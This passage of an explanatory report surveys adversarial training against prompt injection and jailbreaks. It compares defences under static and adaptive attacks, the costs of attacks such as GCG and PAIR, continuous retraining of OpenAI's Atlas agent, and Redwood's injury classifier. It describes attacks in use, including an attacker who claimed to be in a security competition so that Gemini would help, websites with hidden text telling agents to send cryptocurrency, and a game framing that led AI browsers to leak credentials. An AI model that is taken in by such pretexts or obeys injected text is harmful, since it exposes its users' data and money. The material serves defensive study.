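where h stands for the activations of the model in training, h₀ for those of the original model, and the sum runs over all layers and shared tokens. The aim is for the model to reach the point of answering in the same internal state as if the injection weren't there.

On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, static injections from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time after output training and 29.6% after activation training. Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model. These attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time against the output-trained model and 37.0% against the activation-trained model.

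The two pairs of figures come from different benchmarks, which may account for part of the reversal. Activation training also did better than output training against adaptive injections on three of the other four models, although neither method gave much protection on Gemma-4. On Phi-4, output training was more robust but damaged performance on clean tasks. When Shah and colleagues used both methods against jailbreaks, the two were about equally robust to adaptive attacks on GPT-OSS-20B.

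Both methods used the same simple injections for training, so the choice of training attacks can't explain the difference. Output training may teach a model to recognise the injections it was trained on, in which case an attacker can get past it with one that looks different. This explanation fits earlier research, cited by Shah and colleagues, which found that output training pushes a model's activations for clean and attacked prompts further apart, while activation training brings them closer together.

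An attacker doesn't need any skill to change the ranking of two defences. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), an average unseen attack string succeeded 5.2% of the time against a trained defence and 13.3% against a defence that cleans the input before the model reads it. When the attacker could try 34 fixed strings on each item and keep the best, the rates rose to 57.1% and 54.0%, so the input-cleaning defence did slightly better.

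### Training attacks that are too alike

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between static and adaptive attacks for seven existing defences on two small open models. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful static attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

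The next table compares three of these defences with RETA, the method He and colleagues propose. PIGuard is a classifier that screens the text an agent retrieves. MELON runs a second, hidden copy of the task to check whether retrieved text is steering the agent. MetaSecAlign trains the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. The figures are averages over five static and six adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B.

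| Defence | Static attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed | User's task finished under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 65.4% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 59.6% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 55.8% |

The four defences performed almost equally against static attacks, but their failure rates against adaptive attacks ranged from 2.9% to 33.8%. PIGuard offered no protection once attackers could revise their text.

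The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between the two columns. The static attacks covered 420 cases, but adaptive attacks take so much computation that He and colleagues ran them on only 40, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable there. PIGuard failed on about 14 of the 420 static cases. If all 14 were among the 40, its static failure rate on those cases would have been 35%, and there would be no gap. That is unlikely, but the paper doesn't give static rates for the 40 cases. The ranking within the adaptive column is unaffected, because every defence faced the same 40 cases.

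He and colleagues give two explanations for the failures. One is that the defences judge whether text looks like an injection, so an attacker can reword it until it doesn't. The other is that the examples used in adversarial training often cover too few strategies, even when a strong attacker writes them.

To demonstrate the second problem, they trained an attacker with reinforcement learning, which converged on two templates, and added its successful injections to a set of static ones. After the defender was trained on this mixture, one unfamiliar family of static attacks succeeded more often, at 30.7% compared with 25.7% before. A new adaptive search still succeeded in 40.0% of cases, down from 57.5%. Average success across five static families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but two of those families were the attacker's two templates.

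RETA rewards its attacker for variety as well as success. A language model describes the strategy behind each injection, and the attacker gets more reward the less a dictionary of known strategies explains that description. Successful new strategies go into the dictionary, so repeating them earns less. The defender then trains on the collected attacks. Before each action, it has to reason about whether the action follows from the user's request, and it earns reward for rejecting the injected task and for finishing the user's.

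The adaptive search succeeded in 50.0% of cases against a defender trained only on static attacks, 17.5% against one trained on the varied attacks, and 7.5% against one trained with the full method. This supports the diagnosis, but there were only 40 cases, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of strength. In a more direct test of the variety reward, one unfamiliar attack had a final success rate of 20% with the reward and 25% without it.

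RETA's advantage over MetaSecAlign is also less certain than it looks. On Qwen3-4B, adaptive attackers succeeded about 7 times in 240 against RETA and 30 times against MetaSecAlign. On Llama-3.1-8B, the counts were 9 and 12. RETA's attacker trained against a frozen model, so its result suggests that training on attacks collected in advance can protect well against some adaptive attackers if the collected attacks cover enough strategies.

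### What real attackers do

Defenders of realistic training can reasonably reply that adaptive tests measure what a determined attacker could do with thousands of queries, but most people who attack AI systems may never make that many.

Google searched a large public archive of web pages for prompt injections. It used known phrases to find candidates, which a language model and human reviewers then checked. Many were pranks, attempts to promote a business or instructions for AI agents to stay away. The few that tried to steal data were mostly crude experiments by website owners. Google found no significant use of the advanced attacks that researchers published in 2025.

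The method is biased towards this conclusion, since a search for known phrases will miss attackers who avoid them. The archive also leaves out most social media and can't include private email. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments.

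Some attackers adapt, but put little effort into it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker with links to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system the attacker had already broken into. When Gemini refused, the attacker claimed to be taking part in a security competition, and Gemini helped. According to Google, the attacker kept using this pretext for several weeks. An Iranian group similarly posed as students.

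Behaviour like this makes a realistic distribution out of date even when the attacker does no optimisation. The attacker switched to a different kind of prompt after one refusal, and used it often after it worked once. Staying with the same trick also gives a developer time to respond. Google says it has since strengthened both its classifiers and the model against such requests. Defending against them is difficult because a real competitor might send the same prompt for a harmless reason.

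In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how fast human-written jailbreaks changed during 2023. They trained a detector, a separate model that flags jailbreaks, on one month of prompts and tested it on the next nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose gradually from 0.2% to 5.5%, an increase that matters if many people are sending jailbreaks.

The data only approximate real use. Most of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked, and Piet and colleagues used the votes to estimate how often people would use each template. They also assumed that attackers knew nothing about the detector. But anyone who tries a chatbot can see its refusals, so attacks on the model itself may change faster.

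### How much an attack costs

A defence that an adaptive attacker can beat may still be useful if beating it takes enough work. Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this idea to language models by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses.

Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate how much computation an attack needs to break half of the requests. They add up the attack's operations, plot the share of requests it breaks against the total, and read the amount off the plot. Reading or writing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes roughly 2NL operations, and calculating a gradient adds about twice that number. An attack that fills in ready-made templates needs only the target's answer and a judge's verdict on each try. PAIR also needs a model to rewrite the prompt. GCG tests 128 candidate strings at every step, so its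 steps take far more computation.

On the final version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, GCG needed 504 trillion operations, PAIR 72 trillion and the templates 26 trillion. An attacker who wants to save effort would use the templates, so a defence raises the real work factor only if it makes the easiest effective attack harder. Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B increased the computation PAIR needed by 43%, but increased it by only 16% for the templates, which already needed less than PAIR.

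These amounts are also very small. Running GCG for ten steps on each of 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one chip, or about one to three minutes per request. Shi and colleagues found that a highly effective injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to produce. If people with real targets rarely use such attacks, computing costs can't be the reason. They may lack the skill, or expect to make too little money from an AI agent that doesn't reliably do what they want.

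Human effort may be a better measure for well-defended systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that expert testers needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one system as in another released six months earlier. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports what appears to be the same increase, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The longer times also reflect all of a system's safeguards, and adversarial training may be only one of them.

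Raising the cost of an attack deters attackers less when they can reuse it more often. Suppose an injection costs $10 to find and earns an average of 5 cents per target, after allowing for failures. The attacker breaks even after 200 targets. If a defence makes the injection 40 times as expensive to find, the attacker needs 8,000 targets. That would probably deter someone who wants one person's data, but not someone sending the text to a million inboxes. Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that strings optimised on one model sometimes work on another, which lets attackers spread the cost over more targets.

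### Retraining on newly found attacks

A developer can limit an attack's reuse by retraining the model soon after the attack appears, which also keeps the training distribution closer to current attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a process for Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can click, type and send messages for the user.

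OpenAI trained an attacking model to find injections that work on the agent. Like GPT-Red, it revises its drafts after testing them, using a simulator that returns the agent's private reasoning and actions. The attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports, including some that led the agent through dozens of steps.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. It had released one such version to all Atlas users by December 2025. It also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. When OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate it and put it through the same process. The training attacks therefore reflect both what a strong attacker can find and what real attackers do.

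Whether retraining keeps pace with new attacks depends first on how soon a fix is released after an attack appears. If outsiders find two new working strategies a month, and each lasts six weeks before a retrained agent reaches users, an average of three will be working at any time. Halving the delay would halve that number, and so would finding half of the strategies internally before outsiders do.

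A separate detector is easier to update than a large model. Piet and colleagues retrained theirs every week on labels it had produced itself, and over the whole period it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Monthly retraining worked equally well in the last month of data. But when the detector started with only one week of human-labelled examples, monthly retraining caught fewer jailbreaks than weekly, because the detector was learning from more of its own mistakes.

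Frequent updates helped only while attacks changed gradually. The same detector had no GCG or AutoDAN attacks in its data, and it caught 14% of the successful GCG attacks and 10% of the successful AutoDAN attacks. A developer that waits for attacks to appear in its logs has the same weakness, which is a strong reason to also run an internal attacker.

The internal attacker has to look for weaknesses where outsiders will. OpenAI's can see the agent's private reasoning, and OpenAI can give it far more computing power than most outsiders have. But OpenAI needs to find every important weakness, while an outsider needs only one. Each fix also has to cover related attacks, or the next rewording will get through, as happened when He and colleagues trained on two templates. GPT-Red's results suggest that fixes can generalise to stronger attacks from the same source. More computing power may not be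 enough by itself, since Howe and colleagues found that attacks on classifiers succeeded more often when both sides increased their computing budgets.

Six months after OpenAI described the process, the security firm LayerX bypassed the safeguards of several AI browsers, including Atlas, with a fairly simple attack, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. The attack made the browser's agent treat a request for sensitive data as part of a game. According to Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, all six tools that LayerX tested leaked data, and most of their makers had not yet fixed the problem.

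Atlas may have become harder to break than before, even though one attack succeeded. OpenAI gave no success rates in its account, so outsiders can't tell how much each round of retraining helped or how long new attacks kept working. The company expects attackers to keep adapting and says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Google takes a similar view of its Workspace products. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

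## How much a single failure costs

If some attacks will always get through, a developer has to decide which are most important to stop. The choice depends partly on facts, such as how many attackers there are and how often they succeed. It also depends on how much worse one failure is than another, and on whether the developer wants to reduce total harm or avoid any serious failure.

### Weighting attacks by harm

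Suppose a chatbot faces a million casual attempts and a hundred expert attempts a year. The table shows the casual attempts and two versions of the expert ones.

| Attackers | Attempts | Success rate | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 | 10,000 |
| Expert, serious harm | 100 | 50% | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Expert, minor harm | 100 | 50% | 10 | 500 |

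If the experts do serious harm, halving their success rate prevents 250,000 units of harm, while halving the casual attackers' rate prevents 5,000. Training should then prioritise expert attacks, even though they make up only one attempt in 10,000. If the experts do minor harm, halving their rate prevents 250 units, and halving the casual attackers' rate prevents 20 times as much.

Experts are probably harder to stop, but that doesn't change the first result. Lowering their success rate from 50% to 49% would still prevent 10,000 units of serious harm, twice as much as halving the success rate of casual attackers.

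The developer can only estimate the number of expert attempts, here 100. At 10,000 units per success, two expert attempts do as much expected harm as all the casual ones, so the choice would change only if the estimate were more than 50 times too high. At 10 units per success, it would take 2,000 expert attempts to match the casual ones, 20 times the estimate. The estimate matters most when expert and casual attempts do similar total harm. At 300 units per success, 100 expert attempts do 15,000 units of expected harm and the casual ones do 10,000, but fewer than 67 expert attempts would do less harm than the casual ones.

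The number can also jump if an expert publishes a working attack. If 1% of the casual attempts used it and succeeded as often as the experts' attempts, at 10 units of harm per success, they would cause 50,000 units of harm. The minor-harm attack would then deserve priority after all.

The same calculation should include wrongful refusals. If training against the experts made the model refuse 100,000 more harmless requests, and each refusal did 0.1 units of harm, the refusals would do 10,000 units of harm in total. The training would still be well worth it if it prevented 250,000 units of harm, but not if it prevented only 250.

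A developer can put these weights into the loss and still minimise a plain average, so caring about rare disasters doesn't by itself require a low temperature in the formula that moves training from the average towards the worst case.

### Reducing harm or avoiding any failure

An average counts fifty failures as fifty times as bad as one. That is wrong if the first failure would be irreversible, which is Christiano's reason for wanting worst-case guarantees. The relevant measure is then the chance that at least one attack succeeds. The next table compares the two goals for the hundred expert attempts that would do serious harm if they succeeded, assuming that the attempts succeed or fail independently.

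| Success rate per attempt | Expected harm | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 99.4% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% |

Cutting the attack success rate from 50% to 5% removes 90% of the expected harm, but at least one failure during the year is still almost certain. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% prevents only 9,000 units of harm but makes a year without any failure likely. A developer who wants to reduce total harm therefore gains most from the early reductions, while one who wants to avoid any failure gains almost nothing until attacks rarely succeed.

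Avoiding any failure is a sensible goal when one successful attack does most of the possible damage. It makes less sense for password theft, where fifty thefts are much worse than one, so preventing most of them greatly reduces the harm.

### Tolerating a small share of failures

Probabilistically robust learning, proposed by Robey and colleagues, is a compromise between the average and the worst case. The classifier must label an image correctly under all but a fraction ρ of random distortions, so if ρ is 1%, it must be right under at least 99% of them.

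The corresponding target for training is the value at risk, a term from finance. It is the lowest level that the loss exceeds under no more than a share ρ of the distortions. Because it is hard to minimise directly, Robey and colleagues use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share ρ:

CVaR = min over α of α + E[max(L − α, 0)]/ρ

Suppose an image has 100 equally likely distortions, of which 95 cause a loss of 0.1, four cause a loss of 1 and one causes a loss of 20. The average loss is about 0.34 and the worst is 20. With ρ at 5%, the value at risk is 0.1, the same as it would be without the five worst distortions. The conditional value at risk is 4.8, which is the average loss over those five.

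Training on the conditional value at risk therefore counts the worst distortion only if the algorithm happens to sample it. The algorithm draws distortions at random and doesn't search for damaging ones, so it will probably miss a very rare failure. The table shows how much this matters on CIFAR-10. An image counts in the third column if the classifier gets it right under at least 99% of random distortions.

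| Training | Unaltered images | Random distortions, ρ = 1% | Projected gradient descent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The probabilistically robust classifier kept nearly all of its ordinary accuracy and handled random distortions best. Against an attacker that searched for inputs it would misclassify, it did no better than a classifier with no robustness training.

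An attacker may succeed just by trying distortions at random. If 1% of distortions fool the classifier, someone who tries 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. Tolerating a small failure rate is therefore safe only against an attacker who gets very few random attempts.

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 image models and concluded that adversarial training usually protects better against random distortions too. In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, an adversarially trained classifier withstood at least 99% of distortions on 98.0% of images, compared with 92.6% of images for one trained with CVaR.

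However, these percentages leave out images that the classifier gets wrong before any distortion. *PRBench* treats the inclusion of such images in Robey and colleagues' code as a possible mistake, but leaving them out favours classifiers that make more errors on undistorted images. Multiplying each percentage by the classifier's accuracy on undistorted images gives roughly 82% of all images for adversarial training and 83% for CVaR, so adversarial training's advantage disappears. It returns for larger distortions. At four times the size, the same conversion gives average accuracies of about 80% for adversarial training and 61% for CVaR.

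*PRBench* also casts doubt on two apparent strengths of the CVaR method. Robey and colleagues describe it as needing much less computation than adversarial training, but in *PRBench* it took about twice as long per epoch. The CVaR classifier also scored 33.5% against a 20-step gradient attack but zero against the C&W attack, which suggests that misleading gradients had weakened the first attack.

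Robey and colleagues also prove that tolerating some failures can reduce the number of training examples a learner needs. For any small share ρ of distortions, they construct a set of classifiers for which withstanding all but that share takes a fixed number of examples, as ordinary learning does, while withstanding every distortion takes a number proportional to log(1/ρ). Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, show that this isn't a general rule. For every tolerance, they find a very simple set of classifiers from which no learner can reliably pick a good one, however many examples it has. They also identify smoother objectives that avoid this problem.

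A more recent method, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026), moves even further from the worst case. It searches for damaging images, then weights each by exp(−cL), where L is the image's loss, so the most damaging ones count least. If c is 1 and the only two images have losses of 1 and 3, the second gets 12% of the weight. The weights are meant to cancel the search's preference for damaging images, so with enough samples the method would minimise the average loss under random distortions. That may be a good objective for random noise, but a developer facing someone who looks for failures needs to give the most damaging inputs the most weight.

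### Preparing for the wrong estimate

Distributionally robust optimisation addresses a different uncertainty, the one about how many experts there are. The developer defines a set U of plausible populations of attacks around its estimate and minimises the average loss under the worst of them:

min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[L]

where Q is one of those populations. If U contains only the estimate, this is the plain average. If it also contains every population made up of a single attack, it is the worst case.

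Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to a 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. They connect it with ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture, even though the second might offer better odds. How large to make U therefore depends partly on how averse the developer is to ambiguity.

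In the minor-harm example, a developer might expect 100 expert attempts but consider 5,000 possible. At 5,000, the experts would do 25,000 units of harm, more than the casual attackers. The developer would therefore prioritise defending against experts if it planned for the worst plausible population, but would mostly ignore them if it planned for its estimate.

A common choice of U is every population within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of the estimate. Raising the number of expert attempts from 100 to 5,000 takes a divergence of only about 0.015. The same divergence would let two equally common attackers move from 50% each to about 58.5% and 41.5%. Even a small U can therefore protect against badly underestimating a rare group.

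The Mistral-7B experiments in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* used this kind of set. The best limit was about 0.1, at which the hardest tenth of the prompts can supply at most about 26% of the training weight. Adding the reweighting to continuous adversarial training lowered average attack success from 10.0% to about 5.7%.

Kuhn and colleagues explain that these sets can't add an attack that the estimate leaves out. The temperature formula has the same limit. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) recommends Wasserstein distance, which avoids this restriction. It measures the least effort needed to turn one population into another, where moving weight between similar cases takes less effort than moving it between very different ones. A set defined by this distance can include unseen attacks that resemble known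 ones.

To use this with language models, a developer would need a good measure of how similar two attacks are. A reworded jailbreak might count as close to the original, but a new technique could be far from everything in the data. A set large enough to include the new technique might also include so many implausible attacks that training would be close to worst-case again.

More data doesn't solve this problem as it would for the newsvendor. Kuhn and colleagues note that the set can shrink as observations accumulate and the estimate approaches the truth. But attackers respond to the defence, so even a very accurate estimate of last year's attacks can predict next year's poorly.

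### Trying to prevent every injury

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to train a language system to continue fan fiction without ever describing an injury to a character. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, which Christiano had proposed. The system read three sentences of a story and added one more. One model wrote possible continuations, and a second, a classifier, rejected those that seemed to describe an injury. An injury that the classifier let through counted as a "catastrophe".

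After training the classifier on ordinary stories, the researchers attacked it in three rounds. Contractors first wrote examples by hand, then GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones, and finally contractors used a purpose-built tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

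The final classifier took about twice as long to fool as the original. The average time to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

Filtering didn't reduce ordinary performance. When people compared filtered stories with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered version 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The researchers set the classifier to reject any continuation with an estimated injury risk above about 0.2%, which excluded roughly a quarter of harmless ones, but the system could write another whenever the classifier rejected one. A chatbot that wrongly refuses a user's question can't correct the mistake so easily.

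Adversarial training didn't measurably reduce failures on ordinary stories either. Among about 100,000 random examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of these. With so few failures, the test could hardly have detected an improvement. Anyone trying to show that a system almost never fails faces the same problem.

The researchers later said their first announcement had been too positive. They had hoped for a system with no failures they could find, but one of them used the tool to get a blatantly violent sentence past the final classifier in only about 40 minutes. They also found that the classifier had barely learned from the hardest examples. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of a held-back set of tool-made examples as safe, although about two thirds of them described injuries.

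The researchers suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks, and thought more frequent retraining would have forced the contractors to find new ones. They also blamed their instructions to the contractors. Any injury counted, and a lower score was better, so the contractors mostly wrote ambiguous cases, such as a hint that somebody had died earlier. The researchers concluded that they should have rewarded the most blatant injuries instead. In effect, the training treated every failure as equally harmful, so most of the effort went into the least serious ones.

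The small classifier often failed because it didn't understand the story, which made the project a poor model of the disasters the researchers feared most. Breaking into a data centre, for example, takes considerable skill, and an AI system with that skill should also be able to learn not to do it. The researchers therefore regarded the project as weak evidence about whether adversarial training could prevent such disasters, and moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically.

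### Extra protection where failures cost most

OpenAI now gives some harms more attention than others. For example, when the GPT-6.2 models were less resistant to jailbreaks, it focused its response on high-risk requests.

Being strict on only a few subjects limits the effect on ordinary users. Suppose questions about dangerous biology make up 0.1% of requests. A model that wrongly refused a fifth of them would refuse 0.02% of all requests, while a model that was equally strict on every subject would refuse 20%. The burden would fall mainly on biologists, who might reasonably want a way to prove who they are.

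A developer can also add a separate safeguard for the most harmful subjects. If a model fails on 5% of attacks, a classifier misses 5%, and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.25%. An attacker who can test them together will look for attacks that beat both, so the real figure could be as high as 5%. A working classifier can hide a weakness in the model behind it, as SecureBio's tests of an early GPT-6.2 Astra showed.
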